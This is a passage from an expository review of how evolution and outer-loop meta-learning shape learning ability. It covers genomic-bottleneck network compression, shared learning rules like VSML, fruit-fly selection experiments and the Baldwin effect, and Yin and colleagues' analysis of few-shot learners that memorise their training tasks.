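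Among networks that had mastered their training sets, those with the map-based encoding needed two training sets to do as well on the full 256 as directly encoded networks did with six. HNN came between the two.

Tonelli and Mouret attribute the difference to regularity, which they measured by counting the ways to swap neurons without changing the network. Every map-based network had at least one such symmetry, as did 80% to 100% of HNN networks. With the direct encoding, the share of networks with a symmetry rose from 20% with one training set to between 60% and 70% with more than six, so a greater variety of tasks also made regular networks more common. Within each encoding, the more symmetrical networks tended to learn better.

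The map-based encoding helps because it can't express most of the fixed answers. A directly encoded network can inherit a connection from light 1 to lever 3 and one from light 2 to lever 1. The map-based rules treat all lights alike and all levers alike, so the only fixed pairing they can build in is each light with its corresponding lever. For nearly every other set of pairings, the network has to learn from the reward. Once evolution finds a mechanism that can learn one association, the encoding also copies it to pairs of lights and levers that no training set required. Tonelli and Mouret compare these extra connections to spandrels, the biologists' term for features that are by-products of selection for something else.

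Regularity didn't guarantee good learning. Some regular networks learned poorly because their symmetries were in the wrong place, and one directly encoded network with few symmetries learned well through a single neuron that controlled all its changeable connections. The task also suits a regular encoding unusually well, because the lights and levers are interchangeable. If lever 1 were always dangerous, the map-based genome would have trouble encoding that fact.

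Every test also used the same four lights and levers, so the networks faced new combinations but not a new kind of task. Even so, an encoding that needs fewer training tasks is useful, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten lights and ten levers would allow ten billion sets, and an outer loop could score only a tiny fraction of them.

### The genomic bottleneck

Mammals could not use a direct encoding even if it were advantageous. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimates that listing the human brain's 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion nucleotides at two bits each, so it is about 600,000 times too small to hold that list. It must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

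He suggests that the bottleneck may favour wiring and learning rules that are useful for many tasks. But he also argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so the rules that pass through the bottleneck must also be able to encode a lot of specific behaviour. He notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which suggests that our genome could have been much larger.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and his colleagues then tested how much specific behaviour a small genome can hold. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

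In each cycle, the outer loop trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and generated a new large network from the small one. It ran 500 cycles for handwritten digits. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

They measured innate performance on images that the networks had not trained on. Guessing would score 10% in each case:

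| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, a network built from a genome about 3,500 times smaller than itself performed nearly as well before any training as a trained network. A genome can therefore be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the network it builds and still encode most of what the network needs to do a task.

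The compressed networks were no faster at learning the task. On CIFAR-10, they started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as a network with random weights, as if they had skipped the first part of training. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of a compressed digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual. The distribution of weight sizes can evidently speed up learning without encoding knowledge of digits. This supports the first reviewer's request for a noise-only comparison in Midler and Vazquez's work.

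Transfer to other tasks depended on what the genome had captured. A network built from a genome evolved on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. A genome evolved on CIFAR-10 was much more useful for recognising photographed house numbers, reducing training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Ordinary transfer of all the uncompressed weights gave the same reduction but used 92 times as many parameters.

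The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with the compressed version, compared with 4.8 with the uncompressed one. When they transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than one that started with random weights. Compression had preserved general features in the early layers and answers specific to CIFAR-10 in the last ones.

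Compression also helped a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for moving forward. Without compression, it often learned to tumble or slide along on its back, while with compression it learned to run normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. The compression was only 4.9-fold, so a modest limit was enough to prevent the tumbling and sliding.

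*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes such compression as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting, and concludes that it lets networks generalise effectively. This fits the results for the cheetah and the early visual layers, but not those for the transfer from digits to clothing. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) presents the importance of compression for general intelligence only as a theory.

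The outer loop of Shuvaev and colleagues also scored only innate performance, the case *N* = 0 in the general objective. It therefore did not select for better learning, and the genome could not change the learning rule. The experiment shows that evolution can encode an innate solution even when the genome has little space, but it doesn't show what a small genome would store if selection rewarded learning.

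### One learning rule at every connection

A recurrent meta-learner such as RL² inherits its weights and stores what it learns in its activations, which are far fewer. A fully connected network of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights but only 100 activations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argue that this leaves plenty of room in the weights for solutions to the training tasks, but very little in the activations for learning new ones.

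Their method, variable shared meta-learning (VSML), reverses the proportions. It replaces each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. All the tiny networks share the same inherited parameters, but each has its own activity, which changes as it exchanges signals with the others. In the main experiments, about 2,400 inherited parameters controlled about 257,200 learned values.

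Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the shared parameters on MNIST. The system processed one image at a time, predicted the digit and then received an error signal based on the correct answer. The outer loop minimised the total error over 500 images, and every run began with random activity. When tested on MNIST, VSML learned faster than a network trained by gradient descent on the same stream of images. It also learned to classify clothing, although the outer loop had used only digits. An ordinary recurrent meta-learner trained in the same way overfitted heavily.

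Further tests used handwritten characters in 62 classes, randomly generated data, and lists of random numbers to be classified by whether their sum was above or below zero. The last two have no structure in common with images of digits. VSML learned these tasks too when the outer loop had not used them, often about as well as gradient descent and slightly faster at the beginning. The recurrent meta-learner and two other kinds of meta-learner did much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

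The small number of inherited parameters can't explain this on its own. The genomic network of Shuvaev and colleagues encoded a nearly complete solution to digit recognition in 1,973 parameters, fewer than VSML has. But that network receives labels identifying the two neurons that each connection joins, so it can give every pixel its own inherited weight. VSML's tiny networks receive no such labels and all follow the same rule, so each can specialise in a particular pixel and digit only through the data. Since the system has no inherited way to tell its ten outputs apart, it can only guess until it has used some correct answers.

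A learning rule shared by every connection can still store the answer to a task. Chalmers's networks also applied one rule to every connection, yet evolution on a single task stored the answer in that rule. The tasks must therefore vary in ways that prevent a shared rule from storing the answers in advance.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues later extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their learner applies one rule throughout and treats its inputs as interchangeable with one another, and its actions likewise. If the left lever gives the reward in every training task, an RL² agent can store "pull the left lever", but a learner that treats all levers alike has to find out which one gives the reward. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues found that these symmetries can improve learning in unfamiliar environments,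 including ones with different observations and actions.

Treating all inputs alike also discards useful knowledge. VSML performed about as well when Kirsch and Schmidhuber scrambled the images with a random transformation, so it apparently made little use of how neighbouring pixels tend to be related. A learner designed for images could use that relationship to learn from fewer examples. VSML also tended to stop improving too early, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested it only on small problems. Its results are still strong evidence of a general learner, because it learned tasks with no obvious similarity to the digits used for selection.

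A constraint outside the learning rule can also affect which rule evolves. In *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2024) simulated animals that learn which ingredients make food nutritious or poisonous. One network estimated the value of the food, and another used the estimate to control movement. Average fitness was 287 when the estimate could only be "good" or "bad", compared with 137 when it could be any number. Restricting the estimate also made the learning rules from separate runs more alike. Swapping movement networks between runs affected fitness significantly only when the estimate was unrestricted, which suggests that evolution had tuned those learning rules to the specific movement networks they evolved with.

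### Noise, variety and a price on connections

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, treat the loss of adaptability as overfitting, in which a system captures accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Their simulated organisms don't learn during their lives. Each has a network of genes that switch one another on and off and turn an embryonic pattern into an adult form. The outer loop shapes the interactions between the genes. The faster process is a short period of further evolution in which only the embryonic pattern changes and the interactions stay fixed.

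The target forms resemble insects made of four parts, such as front wings and antennae, each of which has two useful states. There were eight targets in the family, and the outer loop used three of them, switching from one to the next at regular intervals. Kouvaris and colleagues then gave the evolved gene networks random embryonic patterns and recorded which adult forms appeared:

| Conditions during evolution | Adult forms that the gene network tended to produce |
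|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise between the three training targets |
| New target every 40,000 generations | The three training targets and, less often, three new ones |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first training target |
| Moderate switching, with noise added to the targets | Mostly the training targets, with new ones somewhat more often |
| Moderate switching, with a penalty on strong connections | Much the same as with noise |
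| Moderate switching, with a penalty on every connection | All eight targets |

Variety alone was therefore not enough at any rate of switching. With moderate switching and no other constraint, organisms at first became better at producing both the training targets and the unseen targets. Later they kept improving on the training targets but became worse at the unseen ones. Noise only delayed this decline. A penalty on strong connections prevented it, and a penalty on every connection eliminated the error on the unseen targets.

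The three training targets probably contained misleading coincidences. For example, if front wings and antennae happened to appear together in all three, a connection between their genes would help reproduce those targets but make it harder to produce one part without the other. Connections within each part are useful for every target, so they survive a penalty that removes the less useful connections between parts.

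The same constraints sped up later adaptation. In an earlier version of the paper, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) report that organisms from the noisy environments, or with a penalty on strong connections, reached new targets faster than organisms without these constraints. But none of them reached one particular target within the 2,500 generations allowed. Organisms evolved with a penalty on every connection could reach it, and they adapted significantly faster overall.

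When the penalty was too large, the gene networks captured nothing useful. Kouvaris and colleagues also present the noise level that worked best on the full family, including the unseen targets, but natural selection cannot be guided by performance on unseen targets. The penalty on every connection needed less careful tuning, since it worked over a fairly wide range of values. Its success still depends on targets whose parts vary independently, a structure that a sparse network represents well.

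Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, had found a similar benefit from shared structure in simulations of logic circuits and RNA molecules. When changing goals combined the same subgoals in different ways, populations adapted rapidly to new combinations. Kouvaris and colleagues add that such environments may still produce overfitting unless something limits the connections. Yin and colleagues later applied a related constraint to meta-learning by penalising the information stored in a system's weights.

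Tonelli and Mouret's results seem to suggest the opposite. Their best learners kept many connections that the training sets did not need, and they warn that selection for fewer connections could remove them. In the Skinner box, an unused connection between a light and a lever lets the network learn a future association, whereas in the simulated insects, an unnecessary connection links two parts that should vary separately. A limit on connections helps when it removes the second kind, but it could harm a general learner that depends on spare connections.

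### Inheriting judgements as well as actions

An outer loop can also store what an agent should seek, rather than what it should do. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) let simulated agents inherit both. The agents lived in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and reproduced when they had enough energy. Each agent inherited the starting weights of an action network, which chose its moves and changed through learning. It also inherited an evaluation network, which rated its situation and stayed fixed for life. When a move raised this rating, the agent became more likely to repeat it.

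Populations that combined evolution with learning did better than those with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for much longer and tracked how strongly selection preserved different genes. At first, selection preserved the genes that made the evaluation network rate plants highly, which gave agents a reason to learn to approach them. Later, it preserved the action network genes that made agents approach plants from birth. Selection on the evaluation genes then weakened, and they began to drift.

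The drift did little immediate harm because the agents already approached food by instinct. But their judgement of food had also allowed them to learn that behaviour from experience. If the world had changed and made the instinct useless, agents with degraded judgement would have had less to guide them towards a replacement.

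## Selection experiments with living animals

Researchers who build a simulation decide which behaviours a genome can store. Nobody knows in advance which behaviours a living animal's genome can store, so biologists have to breed many generations under controlled conditions and see what changes.

### Waddington's flies

In 1942, Conrad Waddington proposed that selection could turn an animal's response to its environment into a trait that develops without the environmental trigger. He published his best-known tests of the idea in 1953 and 1956. In the first, he kept fruit fly pupae at 40°C for four hours, about a day after they had formed. Roughly 40% of the adults lacked a crossvein, a short vein that connects two longer ones in the wing. Waddington bred from these flies and repeated the treatment and selection in each generation. From about the 14th generation, a few flies lacked the vein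 even without the heat shock. He bred from those and obtained lines in which most flies lacked it at normal temperatures.

In the second experiment, he exposed fly eggs to ether vapour. In some of the flies, the small balancing organs behind the wings developed to look more like a second pair of wings. After about 20 generations of selection, this change also appeared without ether.

On the usual account, the treatments revealed genetic differences that were already there. Many genes affect how easily the crossvein fails to form, but normal development is robust enough to hide their effects. The vein disappears only when the combined influences against it exceed a threshold. Heat pushes every fly towards that threshold, so the flies that lose the vein are those whose genes already put them closest to it. Breeding from them moves the whole population closer, until some flies cross the threshold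 without heat.

A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose that the flies' distances from the threshold follow a normal distribution, that heat moves each fly by four standard deviations, and that 40% of heated flies lack the vein at first:

| How far selection has moved the average | Flies without the vein, heated | Flies without the vein, not heated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.001% |
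| 2 standard deviations | 96% | 1.2% |
| 4 standard deviations | over 99.9% | 40% |

Heat gives an experimenter plenty of suitable flies to breed from, whereas without it only about one fly in 94,000 would be suitable at first. The procedure failed with inbred flies, as expected if it depends on existing genetic differences.

Waddington showed that a trait can stop needing its original trigger, but his flies did not learn anything. Heat disrupted their development, and the missing vein helped them only because he chose to breed from flies that lacked it. A learned behaviour also depends on feedback from the animal's own actions, and there may be no mutations that produce the same behaviour from birth, as Downing argued about brains.

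### Flies that learn where to lay their eggs

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected for learning itself. Every generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. One jelly contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies, for the first three hours, and neither did for the next six. The experimenters bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that learned which fruit to avoid, and still remembered, therefore left more offspring. The bitter fruit alternated between pineapple and orange from one generation to the next. Eight populations went through this routine, and eight control populations went through it without quinine.

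The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. From about the 15th generation, the selected populations clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter, while the controls still did not. With more training, the controls learned too. They needed three to five 45-minute exposures to a bitter fruit before they avoided it, while the selected flies needed only one. After seven exposures, both groups avoided it equally. The selected flies also remembered for at least three hours, while the controls forgot within two.

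Flies that had never tasted quinine laid about 58% of their eggs on orange, and this innate preference did not change in 46 generations, partly because selection against it was very weak. A lineage that always lays 58% of its eggs on orange has 58% in the right place in one generation and 42% in the next. Its success over many generations depends on the geometric mean, √(0.58 × 0.42) = 0.494, which is only 1.3% below the 0.5 of a lineage with no preference. A lineage of learners that put 58% of its eggs on the right fruit in every generation would score 0.58, 16% above no preference. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 the selected flies had an advantage of about 15% over the controls.

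The selected flies might have evolved two innate behaviours, one for orange and one for pineapple, with quinine as a switch between them, as in the T-maze simulations that Tonelli and Mouret criticised. Mery and Kawecki tested this in generation 43 with apple and tomato, which the flies had never encountered during selection. The selected flies learned to avoid whichever fruit had been bitter and the controls did not, which a switch between orange and pineapple can't explain.

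After more than 100 generations of selection, Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) gave the flies a harder test in *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster*. They exposed flies to a chemical smell while a machine shook them violently, then to another smell without shaking. Later, the flies chose between the two smells in a T-shaped tube. The flies' actions didn't affect what happened to them during this training, whereas in the egg-laying task they had to land on a fruit and taste it. The selected flies still learned faster. They also remembered better a day after repeated training, although selection had never required them to remember for longer than about six hours.

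The selected flies seem to have done better because selection improved their learning and memory, rather than because they noticed smells more easily. Without training, they avoided the chemical smells no more strongly than the controls did. They also responded like the controls to increasingly diluted fruit juice, and intensive training brought both groups to the same level in the egg-laying task.

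Kawecki (2010), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, concludes that evolution acted on a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. The evidence supports this within limits, since both tasks involved learning that a smell or taste meant something bad. In his thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery (2003) mentions unpublished data in which the selected flies also learned better when rewarded with sugar. That would extend the result beyond punishment, but not to sight or more complex tasks.

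The seven selected populations tested in 2007 had also improved in different ways. Populations with better long-term memory tended to do worse on another form of lasting memory, which survives a brief chilling of the fly. Two experiments six generations apart showed this pattern. Different changes in the brain can therefore raise the same learning score.

Experimenters have selected other insects more directly. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, female parasitic wasps laid eggs in hosts on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, each wasp entered a tube with one yellow end and one blue end, and only those that chose the colour they had trained on became parents. Within ten generations, all four selected lines learned significantly better, while the four control lines showed no consistent change. The training colour varied,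 so an inherited preference for yellow or blue would not have worked. But the wasps could have become better only at learning colours, and a test with the same two colours can't distinguish this from better learning in general.

Robert Tryon bred "bright" and "dull" rats according to how many errors they made in a maze. In 1949, L. V. Searle tested descendants of both groups on a range of other tasks and found that the bright rats were not better overall. The groups also differed in how much food motivated them and how much the apparatus frightened them. Tryon had selected for good maze scores, and a rat can score well because it is hungrier or calmer, not because it learns better.

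### What better learning cost the flies

The quadratic model suggests that selection removes an ability to learn only if the ability itself lowers fitness, as it does in Mery and Kawecki's flies.

Mery placed ten eggs from a selected or control population in a tube with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the adults easy to tell apart. With plenty of food, the selected and control larvae survived equally well. When food was very scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their tubes, while selected flies made up only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between separate selected populations competed just as poorly, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation. The larvae had not yet faced the egg-laying task, so the genes behind better learning reduced their survival whether or not they later used the ability.

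The better learners also lived shorter lives, by about 15% in females and 10% in males. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found the same trade-off in reverse. Flies from populations that other experimenters had selected for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. Kawecki also reports that flies selected to develop on very poor food as larvae became worse learners as adults. Because these separate experiments agree, it is more likely that learning and these traits share genes, and less likely that the original populations lost competitiveness by chance.

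Using the ability to learn also had a drawback. In another of Mery's experiments, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies kept under similar conditions with nothing to learn.

These drawbacks could explain why wild flies learn so slowly even though a few dozen generations of selection can markedly improve their learning. They also suggest that a population would lose some of its learning ability if the ability stopped being useful. Consistent with this, some of the improvement disappeared when Mery and Kawecki suspended selection for five generations. But they suspended it because an insecticide accident had killed many of the flies, so chance may have contributed to the decline.

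### When the right answer never changes

In their first experiment, Mery and Kawecki alternated the right fruit, which rewarded learning and made a fixed preference useless. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (2004), they kept the right fruit the same. They used four groups, each starting with eight populations. In two groups, the next generation always came from eggs laid on orange, and in the other two, it always came from eggs laid on pineapple. Within each pair, one group could first learn from quinine in the wrong fruit, while the other never encountered quinine and had to rely on its innate preference.

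According to theories of fixed behaviour, evolution should build in the right preference, and to some extent it did. Among populations without quinine, the share of eggs laid on orange rose from 58% to 72% in 23 generations when orange was the right choice. When pineapple was the right choice, the share on pineapple rose only from 42% to 47%.

The opportunity to learn affected the evolution of innate preference in opposite ways for the two fruits. Where pineapple was the right choice, flies from the learning populations laid about 55% of their eggs on pineapple without training, compared with 47% in the populations that could not learn from quinine. Where orange was the right choice, the learning populations evolved a weaker innate preference for it than the non-learning populations did. In generation 46, the difference for pineapple was still clear but the difference for orange was no longer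 statistically significant, so the evidence that learning sped up evolution is stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down.

Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning has most influence on flies with no strong preference. A fly that already prefers the right fruit has little to gain, and one that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the other. In an invented example, learning raises one fly's use of the right fruit from 40% to 50% and another's from 50% to 70%. The second fly's relative advantage grows from 25% to 40%, so learning strengthens selection for a better innate preference. For flies with higher starting preferences, learning might raise 60% to 75% and 70% to 80%, which shrinks the better fly's advantage from 17% to 7%. In the analysis by Paenke and colleagues, the first case has a rising gain function and the second a falling one. The flies in the experiment began with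 a mild preference for orange, which would put selection for pineapple in the first case and selection for orange in the second.

The model fits the results, but Mery and Kawecki had not measured how learning affects flies with different innate preferences. They also could not rule out that selection would have favoured the innate preference even without learning. In the learning populations, a fly that innately avoided the wrong fruit also avoided quinine, and contact with quinine might have harmed its later eggs.

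Kawecki calls this experiment the first direct demonstration of the Baldwin effect. That is reasonable if the term means that learning can speed up the evolution of an innate behaviour. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a learned behaviour becomes innate, because every fly could already choose between the two fruits, and innate preference for pineapple rose only from 42% to about 55%.

Learning ability also increased in both groups that could use it. Even the best populations were far from laying all their eggs on the right fruit, so learning could still improve their choices. In Maynard Smith's terms, these flies had begun the second phase of the Baldwin effect before finishing the first.

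In the populations selected to lay on pineapple, orange had been the bitter fruit in every generation, yet the flies' learned response was stronger when the experimenters made pineapple bitter. When orange was bitter, the response was detectable for only the first three hours afterwards, although selection acted on eggs laid in the three hours after that. Mery and Kawecki could not explain this, but these flies had at least not evolved a form of learning that worked only when orange was bitter.

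### Learning some associations more readily than others

In their 2009 experiment, Dunlap and Stephens varied how predictable the best choice was across generations and how reliably a fly's experience indicated it. If orange is the better place for eggs in 80% of generations, following experience works better than an innate preference for orange when quinine marks the wrong fruit 90% of the time, but not when it does so 70% of the time.

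They bred populations under different patterns of change for 30 generations. Some patterns favoured learning and others selected against it, which fits both this reasoning and Stephens's model.

Reliability can also differ between cues. Psychologists have long argued that animals are prepared to learn some associations more readily than others. In the Garcia effect, the standard example, rats readily learn to avoid a taste they met before an illness, but not a light or a sound. According to *Origins of Knowledge* (2015), foraging birds have a similar bias towards certain rules, and tend to move elsewhere after finding food instead of returning to the same place. An animal with such a bias still needs experience but can use some kinds much better than others, so the bias lies between a fixed behaviour and a fully general ability to learn.

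The usual explanation for prepared associations is that they were reliable in the animal's evolutionary past. Before anyone had tested this directly, it was easy to invent a past that fit whatever an animal learned well. In an interview with the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Dunlap called the earlier explanations "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) bred flies for 40 generations, pairing quinine with colours and with odours. In some populations, they made one kind of cue more reliable than the other. Where odour had been reliable and colour had not, flies became better at learning from odour and worse at learning from colour. Where colour had been the reliable cue, flies learned from colour better than from odour.

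The quadratic model with noise gives a simple reason, because its best learning rate, *v*/(*v* + *s*²), falls as the information becomes less accurate. Applied to each cue separately with *v* = 1, the formula gives a best rate of 0.8 for a reliable odour (*s*² = 0.25) and 0.2 for an unreliable colour (*s*² = 4). Selection for learning can therefore also reduce learning from cues that were misleading during selection.

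The improvement in Mery and Kawecki's flies may have carried over so widely because the flies were never punished in the experiment for learning from other cues. An experimenter who tested each of Dunlap and Stephens's fly populations only with the cue that had been reliable for it would see faster learning in both kinds of population and might mistake this for a general improvement.

It is less clear what changed inside the flies. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, argue that in human cognition evolution mostly changes peripheral processes, such as attention, and leaves the central learning mechanisms alone. They also doubt the standard examples and say the evidence for Garcia effects has not held up. A fly that pays more attention to smells would learn about them faster without being better at forming associations. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through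 adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, instead treats prepared learning as adjustments to a common associative mechanism, such as changes in how quickly an association strengthens or fades. On either view, the flies inherited a bias about which information to use and still had to learn which colour or odour was bad.

Dunlap's laboratory kept some of its evolved fly populations to study whether their learning and preferences would generalise, and what disadvantages came with their learning. According to *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on its website, Cognition on the Wing, the laboratory lost those flies when the pandemic closed it, and is still analysing the data it had collected.

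### Changes in wild populations

Selection experiments are short compared with most evolution. The 110 generations that Mery and colleagues cover took little more than four years. Comparing island populations of different ages can show what happens to a flexible trait over thousands of years.

Fabien Aubret and Richard Shine made such a comparison in 2009 with Australian tiger snakes. Snakes swallow their prey whole, so they need large heads on islands where the prey is large. They had lived on some of the islands for less than 30 years and on others for more than 9,000. In the newer populations, snakes grew larger heads in response to eating large prey. In the older populations, snakes had large heads from birth, and diet affected their head growth much less. Genetic assimilation would produce this pattern, including the loss of plasticity, which the fly experiments have not shown for learning.

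The comparison has two weaknesses that a selection experiment avoids. Nobody observed the old populations when they were young, and the islands differ in more than their age. The change is also, again, in development rather than in a learned behaviour, because a snake's head grows in response to what it eats.

Heyes and colleagues found little direct evidence that the Baldwin effect has occurred in learned behaviour, even though models make it plausible. Most of the selection experiments used two kinds of small insect and tested choices between two options. To show that a complex learned behaviour had become innate, an experimenter would need to start with animals that can perform it only after training, and continue selection until untrained descendants perform it too. Changing the task would then show whether those descendants could still learn something else.

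## Few-shot learners that memorise their training tasks

Machine-learning researchers can easily test a system before it has learned anything and then change the task, which is very hard to do with animals. They have often done this with few-shot learners, which get only a few examples of each task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) found that such a system can score almost perfectly in training while ignoring the examples.

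In a typical task, a network sees one labelled picture from each of five classes and must then label new pictures from the same classes. Experimenters normally shuffle the labels for every task, so dogs might have label 3 in one task and label 5 in the next. Because dogs have each label equally often over many tasks, a network that ignores the examples is right 20% of the time, and it can do better only by using them. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all.

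A few-shot learner can memorise its training tasks if each class keeps the same label in every task. Yin and colleagues divided the 64 training classes of MiniImagenet among five labels and built each task by drawing one class per label. This allows 342,732 combinations of classes (12 × 13⁴), but one ordinary classifier that sorts the 64 classes into five groups solves all of them. It can score 100% in training without using the labelled examples in each task, but it has no stored label for a new class, so it can only guess.

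About ten tasks were enough to produce a general learning rule in Chalmers's simulation, yet hundreds of thousands need not be enough here, because they never contradict one another. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat y^{*};\mathcal D\mid x^{*},\theta)=0$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of examples for the current task, $x^{*}$ is a new input, $\hat y^{*}$ is the system's answer and θ is the set of weights from the outer loop. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it is zero because changing the examples would not change the answer.

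A system's innate performance on its training tasks shows how far it has gone in this direction. Yin and colleagues measured it and then tested the same systems on new classes, with and without a penalty that they designed to prevent memorisation:

| Fixed-label tasks | MAML: training tasks, before examples | MAML: new classes, after examples | With penalty: training tasks, before examples | With penalty: new classes, after examples |
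|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 21.0% | 41.6% | 20.2% | 53.8% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), 20 classes, 1 example each | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 45.1% | 50.7% | 5.0% | 94.1% |

With one example per class, MAML memorised nearly all the training answers, and on new classes it did little better than guessing, which would score 20% on MiniImagenet and 5% on Omniglot. Its inner loop was still gradient descent, so it could learn in principle, but it started from weights poorly suited to learning from so little data.

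The results with five examples per class are less simple. The 45.1% for Omniglot has a standard deviation of 38.9 points, so some training runs probably memorised the tasks and others did not. On MiniImagenet, MAML had not memorised the labels, since its accuracy before seeing examples was close to chance. It still scored 12 points lower on new classes than the version with the penalty, so memorisation can't be the only reason for poor results on new tasks.

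### Pose prediction

Shuffling labels is easy in classification, but in many problems an experimenter can't reassign the answers. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task and the patient's past responses to drugs are the examples. Which drugs suit which symptoms is fixed, so the system could learn to recognise the patients in its training data and then fail to use a new patient's history.

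The main experiment used pictures of objects lying on a table at random angles. The system had to state how far each object was turned from a reference position specific to that object. It needs examples to do this for an unfamiliar object, because a single picture doesn't show which position counts as zero. But it can recognise each of the 50 training objects and remember its reference position.

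Yin and colleagues gave the systems 15 examples per task and tested them on 15 new objects, with angles rescaled to run from 0 to 10. MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A conditional neural process (CNP), which leaves its weights unchanged and condenses the examples into a list of numbers that it uses to make predictions, had an error of 8.48. If the angles are spread evenly, a system that always answers 5 has an error of 8.33, so the CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. With the penalty, the errors fell to 2.26 for MAML and 2.89 for the CNP.

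Standard remedies for overfitting helped much less. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86. A memorising network can do well on new pictures of the objects it trained on, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

The networks that memorised the reference positions also had lower training error than those that used the examples. A developer who kept the version with the best training score would therefore have chosen a memoriser.

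### A penalty on stored information

Yin and colleagues reason that a network that memorises must store more in its weights than one that gets part of the answer from the examples. To discourage memorisation, they penalise the information about the training tasks contained in θ, which here includes only the weights that the inner loop leaves unchanged.

To make this information measurable, they replace each fixed weight with a normal distribution, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draw a value from it whenever they use the network. Let $\mathcal M$ be all the data from the *N* training tasks. The information that the weights hold about the answers and examples, beyond what the test inputs reveal, is

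$$I(y^{*}_{1:N},\mathcal D_{1:N};\theta\mid x^{*}_{1:N})=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{q(\theta\mid\mathcal M)}{q(\theta\mid x^{*}_{1:N})}\right]$$

The numerator is the distribution of the weights after training. The denominator is their distribution given only the inputs, which is too hard to calculate. Yin and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution *r*(θ), in which every weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The replacement can only make the average larger, so it gives an upper limit:

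$$I(y^{*}_{1:N},\mathcal D_{1:N};\theta\mid x^{*}_{1:N})\le\mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta\mid\mathcal M)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a single weight it is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, but it is pure noise and can't store anything. A weight with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. The outer loop minimises the usual loss plus β times the total penalty, where the developer chooses β.

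Storing information is now worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than the penalty. The examples reveal an object's reference position without any penalty, so there is little reason to store it. Knowing how to judge an angle from a picture is useful for every object, and 15 examples are too few to teach it, so it is worth storing despite the penalty.

A simpler experiment with sine waves shows the effect inside a network. Yin and colleagues gave the network an extra input that identified each training wave's amplitude, so it could memorise the waves instead of using the example points. In the tests, this input was random. The penalty pushed the weights on that input close to zero, and the network went back to working out the amplitude from the points.

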